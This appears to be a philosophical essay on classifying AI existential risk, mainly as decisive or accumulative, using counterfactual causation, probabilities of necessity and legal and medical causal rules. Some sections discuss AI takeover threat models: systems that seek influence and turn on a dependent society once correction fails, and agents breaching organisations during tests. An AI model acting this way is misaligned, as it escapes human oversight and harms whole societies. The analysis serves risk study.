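How to classify a hybrid pathway depends on whether the trigger would have ended a healthy society too. If so, the catastrophe was decisive, erosion was only a risk factor for it, and the objector is right. If not, the trigger was not decisive on its own.

Whole numbers make the test easier to apply to the war example, so we can imagine 10,000 centuries of each world. We assume that erosion makes wars more frequent but no larger, and that any war that would end a healthy world would also end an eroded one.

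| In 10,000 centuries | Healthy world | Eroded world |
|---|---|---|
| Major wars | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Terminal wars | 5 | 600 |
| Terminal wars that would have ended a healthy world | 5 | 10 |

The objector is right about 10 of the 600 terminal wars in the eroded world. A healthy world would have recovered from the other 590. But if a war has only a 1% chance of ending the eroded world, there are only 20 terminal wars, and the objector is right about half of them. So the strength of the objection depends heavily on how often an eroded world would fail to recover from a war that a healthy one would survive, which nobody has a good estimate of.

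Erosion also matters in the ten cases where the objector is right. It doubled the number of wars, so about five of the ten would not have happened without it. When erosion only makes a self-sufficient trigger more likely, the objector's first premise is false but the conclusion is true. For example, an AI arms race that ends in all-out nuclear war has done more than lower resilience, yet the war may be as decisive as any in the literature. When erosion only makes people less able to withstand or recover from a trigger, the first premise is true, but that loss of resilience is how a survivable trigger becomes terminal.

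The next table sorts some examples by where the trigger came from and how large it was.

| | The trigger would have ended a healthy society | A healthy society would have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Erosion helped to produce the trigger** | An AI arms race leads to an all-out nuclear war that no society could survive | Years of hacking lead to a grid attack that a divided society can't repair |
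| **The trigger came from elsewhere** | A gigantic asteroid hits a society with AI troubles | A natural pandemic hits a society that no longer trusts its doctors |

The objector is right about the cases in the left-hand column, wherever the trigger came from. One route that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe doesn't fit in the table, because it needs no further event. AI surveillance could help make a repressive government permanent, which would already be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

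The assumption that erosion makes wars no larger is doubtful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that rivalry could lead some governments to develop biological weapons. AI might also help terrorists to design a pathogen. If erosion makes triggers bigger, more of them will be sufficient on their own, and more cases will support the objector. The more that AI harms add to the size of the final trigger, the better the result fits the decisive hypothesis.

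### Christiano's sudden ending

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano follows his slow ending with a sudden one, which he calls "going out with a bang". Training can produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence, because systems that do this tend to spread. At first they fail in small and obvious ways. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or an automated police system might start seizing property. People learn to prevent these failures, but they also keep automating, until they could not recover if many systems failed together. Systems that had behaved well because people could correct them then have less reason to keep doing so. Christiano's examples of when such a failure might occur are a conflict between states, a natural disaster and a serious cyberattack.

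In this story, growing reliance on AI is the erosion. If the trigger is an earthquake, a less automated society would have recovered from it, so the earthquake was not decisive on its own. The objector will reply that the real trigger was the failure of the AI systems, which amounts to a takeover. The test is harder to run on that failure, because it consists of systems turning against a society that depends on them, and removing the dependence would also remove most of the failure.

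Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's post left readers thinking that no robot armies would seize control of the world. In the comments, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) agreed that robot armies were an important part of the sudden ending. But he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". If he is right, the takeover might succeed only because people were divided or already in trouble, in which case it would not be self-sufficient.

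He added a qualification that favours the objector. He worried that stressing this point would make unity and stability look like a solution when they were only a stopgap. If AI systems keep getting stronger, a healthy society that could defeat them this year may be unable to do so in ten years. Resilience would then have delayed the takeover until AI systems were strong enough to succeed without erosion.

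Readers of the post also disagreed about whether the systems would all fail together. The most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. The world might also not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make such coups likely. But many commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at around the same time, apparently without much coordination. AI systems might likewise not need to coordinate if they all noticed the same opportunity.

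In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author wrote that gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it increased the risk of a takeover, much as races between AI developers do, and admitted that the paper didn't develop the point. This higher risk doesn't settle how to classify a takeover that happens. The takeover is decisive if it would have succeeded without disempowerment, even if disempowerment made it happen sooner, but it is not decisive alone if it succeeded only because machines already ran the army and collected the taxes.

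AI systems have already caused some small shocks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These intrusions are evidence that AI can cause shocks that nobody ordered, but none came close to being existential.

### MISTER under the same test

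In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, erosion does all three things. Hijacked household devices make the grid attack more likely, faults in AI systems add to the damage, and years of disinformation get in the way of the response.

The same attack would probably not have ended a healthy world. In July 2012, grid failures cut off a part of India where more than 600 million people lived, and engineers restored most of the power within about a day. Grey and Segerie class an AI cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure as a catastrophic risk, from which people can eventually recover, rather than an existential one. An attack that destroyed equipment on three continents would be much worse than either case, and could kill millions of people if the power stayed off for months. But it would be terminal only if healthy governments never replaced the equipment, which is very hard to believe when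 other continents would still have electricity.

So the objector is wrong about MISTER if the attack was the trigger. The wars that follow are harder to judge, because Kasirzadeh says that they might involve unregulated AI weapons but not how large they become. If they end in a nuclear exchange that would have destroyed even a healthy world, the objector is right, and the blackout was one more step towards a decisive catastrophe. Private laboratories in the scenario also use AI to make deadlier pathogens, though these play no part in the collapse. If a laboratory had released a pathogen that no society could survive, that would also have been a decisive catastrophe.

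Anyone who runs this test has to decide how much AI the healthy world has. If it has no AI in its hospitals, the attack does less damage partly because less can break. If it has as much AI as the world of MISTER, its hospitals may fail too, and the attack comes closer to being sufficient on its own. The test is fairer to the objector if it keeps the AI and removes only the distrust, unemployment and other harms. The healthy world would probably still recover, because its governments could work together and people would follow instructions, but it would lose more lives than it would without AI in its hospitals.

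Even the eroded world might recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither widespread infrastructure failure nor a failure to recover within some limited period is enough to establish an existential outcome. Ten years without reliable electricity would be terrible, but people might still restore it afterward.

### When the abrupt event comes first

A hybrid pathway can also run in the opposite order, with an abrupt event starting a slow decline. Kasirzadeh cites research on how surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic sped up the adoption of AI monitoring. In an emergency, people may hand decisions to any system that seems able to cope, and may not take them back afterwards. Similarly, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that a great-power war might raise existential risk even after it ended, if it had encouraged governments to develop new weapons.

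In the earlier model of stress and repair, a drop in the yearly repair rate from 10% to 7% was enough to push society past the threshold in about fifteen years. A pandemic could cause that drop suddenly, and society could then cross the threshold years later without a dramatic event at the time.

In this case the objector has an abrupt event, but it comes at the start of the decline. People could have stopped the decline at any time in those fifteen years by raising the repair rate back to 10%, so the pandemic didn't settle the outcome. If the pandemic had permanently destroyed the means of repair, collapse would have been inevitable from the start, and it would make sense to call the pandemic a decisive catastrophe that took fifteen years to play out. Whether an early shock is decisive depends on whether people can undo its effects, however long society lasts afterwards.

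### Two types or one spectrum

In their classification of AI risks, Grey and Segerie apply Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to what they call "systemic risks". These are the dangers that come from building AI into society, rather than from people misusing AI or from AI systems having the wrong goals. The accumulative kind includes mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and the loss of any shared sense of what is true. But they describe systemic risks in general as arising when AI gradually undermines human agency. So vulnerability builds up before the decisive kind too, and the two kinds differ mainly in how they end. Grey and Segerie also expect most real risks to combine several of their categories.

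An objector could argue against Kasirzadeh that if vulnerability builds up on both routes, and most catastrophes would be hybrid, then catastrophes lie on a single spectrum rather than falling into two types, with more erosion at one end and a bigger trigger at the other. This objection is largely right. Kasirzadeh concludes that the decisive and accumulative routes work through "fundamentally different causal mechanisms", but a hybrid pathway uses both. She allows that other routes may exist, so she could accept hybrids and keep her main claim, but she would have to stop treating the two types as a complete list.

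Even a spectrum from "mostly erosion" to "mostly trigger" may be too simple, because it can place very different cases close together. Erosion can make a trigger more likely without making it more harmful, or the reverse.

The objector originally argued for the collapse conclusion, that every accumulative catastrophe is a decisive one with a longer lead-up. A spectrum doesn't support that conclusion, because it would include cases at the far end, where a society falls to a shock it would once have withstood.

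Where a case falls on the spectrum also affects what people should do about it. Imagine a badly eroded world that faces five independent dangers, such as war, pandemic and blackout, each with a 6% chance of ending it this century. The chance that at least one does so is about 27%. Preventing war would reduce this only to 22%, because the other four dangers would remain. Suppose that each danger, like the war in the earlier example, has a 20% chance of striking this century and would end a healthy society in only 0.5% of those cases. Restoring society's resilience would then cut the combined chance to about 0.5%, even if all five dangers remained as likely to strike.

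In a second hypothetical world, the only danger is a 27% chance of a superintelligence that no society could survive. Repairing the power grids and restoring public trust would leave the risk at 27%, unless it also made people less likely to build the superintelligence. Preventing the superintelligence would remove the risk. The two worlds are equally dangerous, but the spending that works in one would be mostly wasted in the other.

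Kasirzadeh's proposals are split in the same way. She recommends centralised control of advanced AI for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find. She wants governments to have both. Hybrid pathways are a good reason to agree with her, since either measure could prevent the catastrophe on such a pathway. But they also make it harder to decide how much to spend on each measure.

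The objector is also right that some cases in the middle have no natural label. Suppose a particular war would have a 40% chance of ending a healthy world and an 80% chance of ending an eroded one. The test depends on whether a healthy world would have recovered, and in this case it probably would have, but not certainly. Those two probabilities would be more useful to a government preparing for such a war than an argument about whether to call the war decisive.

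## Testing whether the erosion or the trigger caused the catastrophe

Suppose a war destroys an eroded world, and a healthy world would have recovered from the same war. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis can argue that the erosion caused the catastrophe, because people would have survived without it. Someone who blames the war can use the same reasoning, because the eroded world would have carried on without the war.

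Both sides remove one cause, either the war or the erosion, from the story and check whether the outcome changes. In the simplest case, this test can't distinguish between the two causes. It often can once someone specifies what would have replaced the one removed.

### Counterfactual dependence

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis made the test precise. One event depends counterfactually on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To check this, we imagine the possible world most like the real one in which the second event doesn't happen. Lewis normally keeps history unchanged until just before that event and lets things unfold from there. Removing the war therefore leaves decades of erosion in place, but if we remove the erosion, we also lose whatever it led to, which might include the war.

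Lewis holds that dependence is enough for causation, so the erosion and the war both caused the catastrophe. He limits his analysis to events in the everyday sense, such as battles and deaths, and thirty years of declining trust is a long series of events rather than a single one. But he accepts that other things can be causes too.

Lewis doesn't rank causes. He says he has nothing to say about how people pick one of them as "the" cause, or the "real" or "decisive" one. His account therefore doesn't support the objector's fourth premise, that the further event is the decisive one. If the catastrophe depends on both the erosion and the war, the objector needs some reason besides dependence to call only the war decisive.

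### Backup causes

The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her fire, doesn't shoot. If she hadn't fired, the second assassin would have killed the dictator, so the death doesn't depend on her shot, even though her shot caused it.

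Lewis deals with this by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

A war can also have a backup cause. Suppose two countries are quarrelling over a shipping lane and a border, and either quarrel could start a war that their eroded world would not survive. The shipping quarrel starts the war. The collapse doesn't depend on that quarrel, because the border quarrel would otherwise have led to it, but the shipping quarrel still caused the war that caused the collapse. So a defender of the accumulative hypothesis can't deny that a trigger was a cause just because another would have followed.

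Chains of dependence don't solve every case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks and would otherwise have broken it, so the breakage doesn't depend on Suzy's throw at any step. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, concedes that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. In his later theory, causation depends on whether changing how and when one event happened would have changed how and when the other did. If Suzy's rock had been slightly lighter, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas changing the weight of Billy's rock slightly would have made no difference.

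The later theory may count too many things as causes. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, but most people would say it caused the delay, not the fire. Similarly, a shock might bring down a society a month before another shock would have. It changes the date of the collapse, as the rain changed the date of the fire, but unlike the rain it also does the damage.

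Whether the trigger helped to produce the collapse is a separate question from whether the collapse would have happened without it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction that the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins drew between etiologic cases of a disease, which an exposure helped to produce, and excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure. The objector is usually right that the trigger helped to produce the collapse. The reply that blames the erosion is about whether the collapse would still have occurred without the trigger, or without the erosion.

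### From yes or no to a probability

Lewis's 1973 analysis assumes that the past and the laws of nature fix what happens next. Predictions about wars and blackouts are less certain, and even a healthy society might collapse through bad luck. We can therefore say only that a healthy society would have been much less likely to collapse, not that it would definitely have survived. Lewis later accepted that an effect can depend on a cause in this way, by being much less likely without it.

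The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed ways to measure how strong such a dependence is. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the probability of necessity as the chance that, when a cause and an outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when neither occurred, adding the cause would have produced the outcome.

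The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can be very different. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) imagine someone who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would have been unharmed without the shot, so the probability of necessity is close to 1. But a shot like that would almost never hit anyone, so the probability of sufficiency is close to 0.

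Nobody can observe these quantities directly, because the same society can't both have and lack the erosion. But if *p*₁ is the chance of the outcome with the cause and *p*₀ is the chance without it, then under two assumptions

probability of necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

The first assumption is no confounding, meaning that nothing else affects both whether the cause is present and whether the outcome occurs. The second is that the cause never prevents the outcome, so it never saves a society that would otherwise have collapsed. If only the second fails, the formula for necessity still gives a minimum, but if the first fails, its result can be too high or too low.

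Hannart and colleagues apply the formulas to the European heatwave of 2003. They take illustrative values from an earlier study that used a climate model to simulate the world with and without human influence. With these values, a summer at least that hot comes once in 125 years with greenhouse gas emissions and once in 1,250 years without them. The emissions then have a 90% probability of necessity and a 0.7% probability of sufficiency.

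The 90% is uncertain because the study gave wide ranges for how often the event would occur: once in 100 to 1,000 years with the emissions, and once in 350 to 2,500 years without them. If the true figures were 100 and 2,500 years, the probability of necessity would be 96%, but if both were 350 years, it would be zero. These ranges come from a field with detailed physical models, and nobody has an equally good model of how societies collapse.

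The heatwave example still helps answer the objector's first premise, that accumulated harms only lower resilience. Climate scientists often say that emissions didn't cause a particular heatwave and only made such heatwaves more likely. Hannart and colleagues think this can be too cautious, and even wrong. If the heatwave would not have happened without the emissions, they were a necessary cause of it, even if they were not sufficient. Likewise, erosion that "only" made society vulnerable was a necessary cause of the catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened without it.

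### A collapse with two causes

In the earlier war example, a major war had a 30% chance of ending an eroded world and a 0.5% chance of ending a healthy one. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that without a war an eroded world has a 1% chance of collapsing and a healthy one has no chance.

Suppose 1,000 eroded worlds each have a war, and 300 collapse. Without the erosion, five of the 1,000 would have collapsed in the same wars. If erosion never saves a world, those five are among the 300, and the other 295 would have survived without the erosion. The erosion's probability of necessity is therefore 295 out of 300, or about 98%. Without the wars, ten of the eroded worlds would have collapsed. If war never saves a world either, 290 of the 300 would have survived without it, so the war's probability of necessity is about 97%.

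The test therefore favours neither side. The gap of less than two percentage points exists only because one invented figure (1%) is larger than the other (0.5%), and swapping them would reverse it.

Sufficiency gives little support to either side, because neither war nor erosion is close to being enough alone, and even together they usually aren't enough. Adding a war to a peaceful, healthy world would end it only 0.5% of the time, and adding erosion would do so 1% of the time. Where one cause is already present, the probability of sufficiency for adding the other is just under 30%.

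The two probabilities of necessity add up to about 195% because most of the collapses needed both causes and so count towards both totals. If the effects of erosion and war simply added up, the two together would cause collapse 1.5% of the time, and the probabilities of necessity would be 67% and 33%, which sum to 100%. The actual chance is 30%, twenty times as high, because the erosion makes the war far more dangerous.

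However, the shares of a disease attributed to different exposures in a population can add up to more than 100% even when the exposures don't interact, according to *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*. The difference between 1.5% and 30% is better evidence of interaction here.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses a method that gives weights to combinations of causes, so the shares add up to exactly 100%. If none of the five worlds that a war alone would have ended are among the ten that erosion alone would have ended, the method would attribute about 95% of the collapses to erosion and war together, 3% to erosion without the war and 2% to war without the erosion. It would not divide the 95% between erosion and war, and the numbers provide no basis for choosing a division.

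The objector, by contrast, attributes all 300 collapses to the war because it came last. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises health statistics for similarly assigning each loss to a single nearby cause. This makes the causes look independent, as though removing one would prevent exactly the losses assigned to it. The objector would therefore expect repairing the erosion to save no worlds, but it would save 295.

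### If another war would have followed

So far, removing the war has meant leaving the eroded world at peace. But diplomats who prevented one war might only have postponed the fighting. Suppose that, if this war hadn't happened, another comparable one had a 95% chance of taking its place. The chance of collapse without this war is then

0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 1% = 28.55%,

and the probability of necessity for this war falls from 97% to about 5%. If the chance of a replacement is only 10%, the chance of collapse without this war is 3.9%, and the probability of necessity is 87%.

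The erosion's probability of necessity is still 98% in both cases, provided nothing would have replaced it. The argument for blaming the erosion therefore works when the trigger is easy to replace and the erosion isn't. If the war had a 10% chance of being replaced by another trigger, the war and the erosion would still have nearly equal probabilities of necessity.

The objector could answer that the trigger was war in general, not this particular war. Removing every possible war would bring the probability of necessity back up to 97%. That is a fair point, but it changes the objection, which now blames a steady supply of possible wars, any one of which would have triggered the catastrophe, rather than a single decisive event.

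The 5% is also only a minimum. Of the 1,000 eroded worlds, between 285 and 286 on average would still collapse if their wars hadn't happened. The formula assumes that these are among the 300 that actually collapsed. This makes sense if 300 worlds were too fragile to survive any such war and the other 700 were sturdy enough. But if every world was equally fragile and luck decided the outcome of each war, a world that fell to the first war had a 71% chance of avoiding collapse without it, so the probability of necessity would be 71%. Without any assumption about how the outcomes are related, it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

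*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that knowing part of the causal structure can narrow such ranges. Here, it would help to know whether the eroded society had become too weak to survive any war of this size or had a fresh chance of surviving each one. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis who relies on the 5% is assuming that the society had become too weak.

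However, a world with a 70% chance of surviving each war has only a 17% chance of surviving five. The objector can rely on luck if only one more war was coming, but much less if wars would have kept coming until one caused the catastrophe.

### If something else would have weakened society

A defender of the accumulative hypothesis has a similar problem, because things other than AI may also make a society fragile. Suppose that without the AI harms, climate damage, old power grids and bitter politics had a 95% chance of leaving society just as fragile. The chance of collapse with the war but without the AI harms would then be about 28.5%, and the AI harms would have a probability of necessity of only about 5%. If the 95% chance were 10% instead, the probability of necessity would be about 89%.

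The next table shows the probability of necessity for the AI harms and for this particular war, using the formula's minimum throughout.

| | Another war 10% likely to follow | Another war 95% likely to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Other fragility 10% likely** | AI harms 89%, this war 87% | AI harms 89%, this war 5% |
| **Other fragility 95% likely** | AI harms 5%, this war 87% | AI harms 5%, this war 5% |

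Only the top right-hand box clearly supports the accumulative hypothesis. In the bottom left-hand box, fragility would have developed with or without AI, but the catastrophe would not have happened without this war. That case supports the objector's view, although the fragility was still necessary.

In the bottom right-hand box, the chance of collapse is 30%, and it would still be about 27% without either the AI harms or this war, so such a world was already at high risk.

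Distrust, inequality and political division are much older than AI, so real cases may not belong in the top right-hand box, even though small shocks are common and erosion takes decades. Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario describes what AI adds to these problems, but not what the same world would look like in 2040 with less AI. If AI mostly speeds up a decline already under way, AI's harms might be necessary for a collapse in 2040 but not for one in 2060.

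The individual harms can also replace one another. Suppose AI causes six kinds of harm, and any four of them are enough to make society as fragile as it was. Removing any one of them, such as disinformation or unemployment, would then change nothing. Each harm therefore has a probability of necessity of zero, even though the probability for all six together is 98%. Someone who tested the harms one at a time could conclude that AI had nothing to do with the collapse.

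### When erosion also makes the war likelier

The formula assumes no confounding, and hybrid pathways often break that assumption. When erosion makes both a shock and collapse more likely, effects of the erosion can be wrongly attributed to the shock.

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a barometer. Its needle falls before it rains, but holding the needle still doesn't prevent the rain, because low air pressure causes both. Riots could similarly precede a collapse without causing it. Imagine 1,000 eroded worlds, of which 80% have riots, and 1,000 healthy worlds, of which 10% have riots. Suppose that 30% of the eroded worlds and 1% of the healthy ones collapse, whether or not they have riots.

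About 27% of the worlds with riots collapse (241 of 900), compared with about 6% of those without (69 of 1,100). The formula turns these rates into a probability of necessity of 77% for the riots, but the true value is zero because the riots had no effect.

Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, still assuming that the cause never prevents the outcome. It takes the collapse rate in worlds that happened to have no riots, subtracts the rate that all the worlds would have had if nobody had rioted, and divides the result by the share of all worlds that had both riots and a collapse. Here the correction is (6.3% − 15.5%)/12.05%, or about −77%, which cancels the error. But 15.5% is the rate if someone had prevented the riots in every world, and a researcher can't calculate it from a list of past riots and collapses. They would need an experiment, a trustworthy simulation, or enough data on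 erosion to compare eroded worlds only with one another. The calculation for the 300 collapses avoided this problem by making that last comparison.

The opposite mistake is to understate the erosion's role by assuming the war would have happened without it. Suppose a war has a 30% chance of causing collapse in any world, healthy or eroded. If the war happens either way, removing the erosion leaves the chance of collapse at 30%, so the erosion's probability of necessity is zero. But if the erosion doubled the chance of war, as in the earlier example, its probability of necessity is 50%.

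Lewis's way of imagining the missing cause supports the second calculation, because removing the erosion also removes its effects. But the erosion could affect the war without contributing to the catastrophe. In an example by Douglas Ehring, someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame then sets light to something nearby. It seems wrong to say that the salts caused the second fire. AI disinformation could likewise supply the excuse for a war that two governments had already decided to fight. If that war ended the world, the disinformation would have contributed to that outcome only if it had also made the war more likely or more destructive.

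### Choices that change the verdict

The answer also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Lewis points out that if Socrates had fled Athens and been eaten by a lion, he would still have died, but it would have been a different death. Similarly, a war may be necessary for a collapse that starts with the bombing of a particular port on a particular morning, even if some collapse would have happened that decade without the war.

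If an outcome is described very exactly, too many things count as necessary for it. If someone swallows poison after a big dinner and therefore dies more slowly, that slow death would not have happened without the dinner, but few people would say the dinner killed them. A permanent collapse matters because people lose their future, and they lose it whatever triggers the collapse. This is a reason to use the broader description, which makes a replaceable trigger less important.

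Whether the erosion was necessary also depends on how severe an outcome is being explained. Hannart and colleagues find that emissions are necessary but not sufficient for an extremely hot summer, and sufficient but not necessary for a summer that isn't unusually cold. Suppose a war would cause a serious crisis in 95% of eroded worlds and 90% of healthy ones. The erosion's probability of necessity is then only about 5% for the crisis, even though it is 98% for the permanent collapse. Evidence that the erosion wasn't needed for the crisis is therefore very weak evidence about whether it was needed for the collapse.

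The time window is another choice that affects the result. Hannart and colleagues first considered 2003 alone, then the chance of at least one such heatwave in 200 years. Assuming constant yearly chances, which they admit is unrealistic, the 200-year chance is about one in seven without the emissions and four in five with them. With the longer window, the probability of sufficiency rises from under 1% to about 80%, and the probability of necessity falls from 90% to about 80%.

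Changing the time window can reverse the conclusion about whether the erosion or the trigger caused a collapse. In the earlier model, a fatal shock hits a badly stressed society after about eleven years on average, and a healthy one after about a thousand. Suppose a small shock has just brought down the stressed society. The table gives the probability that the society would have survived to the end of each window without that shock, and the probability that it would have survived if it had been healthy all along.

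| Window after the shock | Necessity of this shock | Necessity of the erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 40% | 99% |
| 50 years | 1% | 95% |
| 5,000 years | under 1% | 1% |

Over one year, the catastrophe required both the shock and the erosion. Over fifty years, it required the erosion but not this particular shock, because another would almost certainly have come. Over five thousand years, it required neither, since even the healthy society would have met a shock it couldn't survive. Anyone who dismisses the erosion on those grounds would have to dismiss this shock too. The reply that blames the erosion works best over a period much longer than the eroded society's average wait for a fatal shock and much shorter than the healthy society's.

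The choice of a healthy society for comparison can matter just as much. The 98% came from comparing the eroded world with one that had a 0.5% chance of collapsing after a war. If today's world is already somewhat fragile and has a 5% chance, the erosion from now on has a probability of necessity of 83%. If the comparison is with the same society a year before the war, when its chance was already 28%, the last year of erosion has a probability of necessity of only about 7%. An objector could repeat this comparison for each year of the decline and find that almost no single year was necessary, even though thirty years together were.

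## How law, medicine and history choose a cause when both were needed

If a society would have survived either the war or the erosion alone, the counterfactual test gives no reason to call either one "the" cause. Lewis was content to leave the matter there, but people in some professions can't. A judge has to decide who pays for an injury, and a statistics office has to file each death under a single heading. Lawyers and doctors have developed rules for choosing, and historians and disaster researchers make similar choices less formally. An objector who says the war was the decisive event needs such a rule.

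### Deliberate acts in law

The best-known legal rule comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Honoré later summarised the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name (2005). Lawyers commonly start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but this test counts too much conduct as a cause. If a doctor carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child born as a result grows up to commit a murder, the murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, yet nobody would hold the doctor responsible for it.

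Hart and Honoré limit responsibility mainly by looking for a later intervention. In one of their examples, someone drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a forest, the smoker caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused it. An extraordinary coincidence can also break the causal connection between the first act and the harm.

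A natural pandemic of the kind that comes every few decades is more like the breeze, so the erosion would remain the cause of the collapse. One that comes once in a thousand years might count as an extraordinary coincidence. A deliberate war looks like the petrol, so the objector would be right about wars.

However, the intervention has to be a free and informed act that aims at the harm, and governments seldom go to war to destroy civilisation. Leaders who expected only to win a province did not intend a permanent collapse. They may also have been misinformed. If AI disinformation convinced them that an enemy was about to attack, whoever deceived them partly caused their decision. Honoré notes that we naturally describe a deceiver as causing the deceived person to act. So when erosion helps to produce a war by deceiving people, the war is a weaker reason to stop looking for earlier causes.

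Another legal rule seems to help the objector more. If someone hits a person with an unusually thin skull and the person dies, the attacker is responsible for the death, even if the blow would only have bruised anyone else. The thin skull existed before the blow, so it doesn't count as a later intervention. By analogy, a country that attacks an eroded society would be responsible for the whole collapse.

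But lawyers need this rule only when a healthy victim would have survived, and the defender of the accumulative hypothesis claims that a healthy society would have survived the trigger. The rule also doesn't excuse anyone who made the victim fragile. Suppose an employer exposes a worker to a chemical that weakens his bones, and a robber later kills him with a light blow. The robber can't use the weak bones as an excuse. The employer might escape responsibility for the death, but would still be liable for weakening the worker's bones.

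The physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed a different rule in 1886, which German courts long followed in civil cases. The rule counts something as a cause of harm only if it made the harm substantially more likely. If someone wrongfully blocks a path and a walker falls into a canal while taking the only other route, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. Someone who wrongfully delays an airline passenger doesn't cause her death when her later flight crashes, because the delay didn't noticeably raise her chance of dying in a crash.

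This rule doesn't separate the war from the erosion, because both greatly increased the risk. In the earlier example, erosion raised the chance that a war would be terminal from 0.5% to 30%, and war raised an eroded world's chance of collapse from 1% to 30%. The rule also has trouble with deliberate acts. If a passer-by throws the walker into the canal, most people would blame the passer-by, even though blocking the path had made an injury more likely.

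### Whether an AI takeover counts as deliberate

People who stage a coup with obedient AI act deliberately, and they aim at the catastrophe itself, because they want everyone else to lose control permanently. Hart and Honoré's rule therefore supports the objector more clearly here than in most wars.

The answer is less clear when an AI system seizes power for itself. Honoré writes that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible, though harm can also come from animals, machines and fires. As the law stands, a court would treat the system more like an escaped animal than a human criminal, and would look for whoever was responsible for it.

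Whether the takeover explains the catastrophe is a separate question. One reason to stop tracing causes at a deliberate act is that a plan explains its outcome very well. Once we know that someone wanted an outcome and worked out how to get it, we have less need to look for earlier causes. This applies equally to an AI system that predicts how people will resist and changes its plan until they can't, whether or not it is conscious.

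Honoré's second reason is that people need to see some results as their own. If we credited everyone who made a student's success possible, including her parents, teachers and doctor, the success would no longer be especially hers. It's hard to see why we should protect an AI system's sense of achievement in this way.

I would treat a planned AI takeover as deliberate when explaining the catastrophe, but I would not excuse the people behind the system, because a deliberate act doesn't excuse someone whose job was to prevent it. A security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't defend itself by pointing out that thieves took the goods.

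None of this would apply if many AI systems gradually took over decisions with permission, as in the slow route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a lawyer could not identify any single act as the intervention.

### The underlying cause of death

Doctors usually look for the cause that started the sequence of events. An international conference agreed in 1948 that death statistics should use the underlying cause, which WHO's *Cause of death* defines as the illness or injury that set off the sequence of medical problems leading to death. For accidents and violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

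A guide for doctors, *Cause of death on death certificate*, gives the example of a patient who dies four hours after a brain haemorrhage. The haemorrhage came from a four-month-old brain tumour, which had spread from a five-year-old breast cancer. The doctor writes the haemorrhage on the first line and the breast cancer, which is the underlying cause, on the last. The doctor lists the patient's high blood pressure and diabetes in a separate part of the certificate, for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain of causes.

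Someone with untreated HIV may die of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal infection that rarely harms people with healthy immune systems. The pneumonia comes last, but HIV is the underlying cause. *Multiple cause-of-death data among people with AIDS in Italy* compares 2,515 AIDS deaths with about 123,000 other deaths. Doctors listed *Pneumocystis* infection on 3.1% of the AIDS certificates and on fewer than 0.1% of the others.

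HIV only removes the body's protection against the fungus, yet doctors still put it at the start of the chain. This goes against the objector's assumption that a factor that only lowers resilience must be a background condition. A pandemic that a healthy society would have contained is like the pneumonia, so the erosion of resilience would be the underlying cause of the collapse.

Medicine's way of choosing a cause is harder to apply to a war. If a patient with HIV is shot dead, the underlying cause of death is the shooting. If someone with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, dies of a shallow stab wound, the statistics record the stabbing as the underlying cause and the haemophilia as a contributing condition. A doctor would therefore agree with a lawyer that the violence caused the death, even though the victim was fragile, and an objector could say that a war is more like a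 stabbing than an infection.

Death required both the stabbing and the pneumonia, so doctors distinguish them by convention rather than by the counterfactual test. The stated aim of the coding instructions in the *International Classification of Diseases* (2019) is international comparability. Researchers can compare murder rates if every country records stabbings in the same way, even if another rule would have been equally reasonable.

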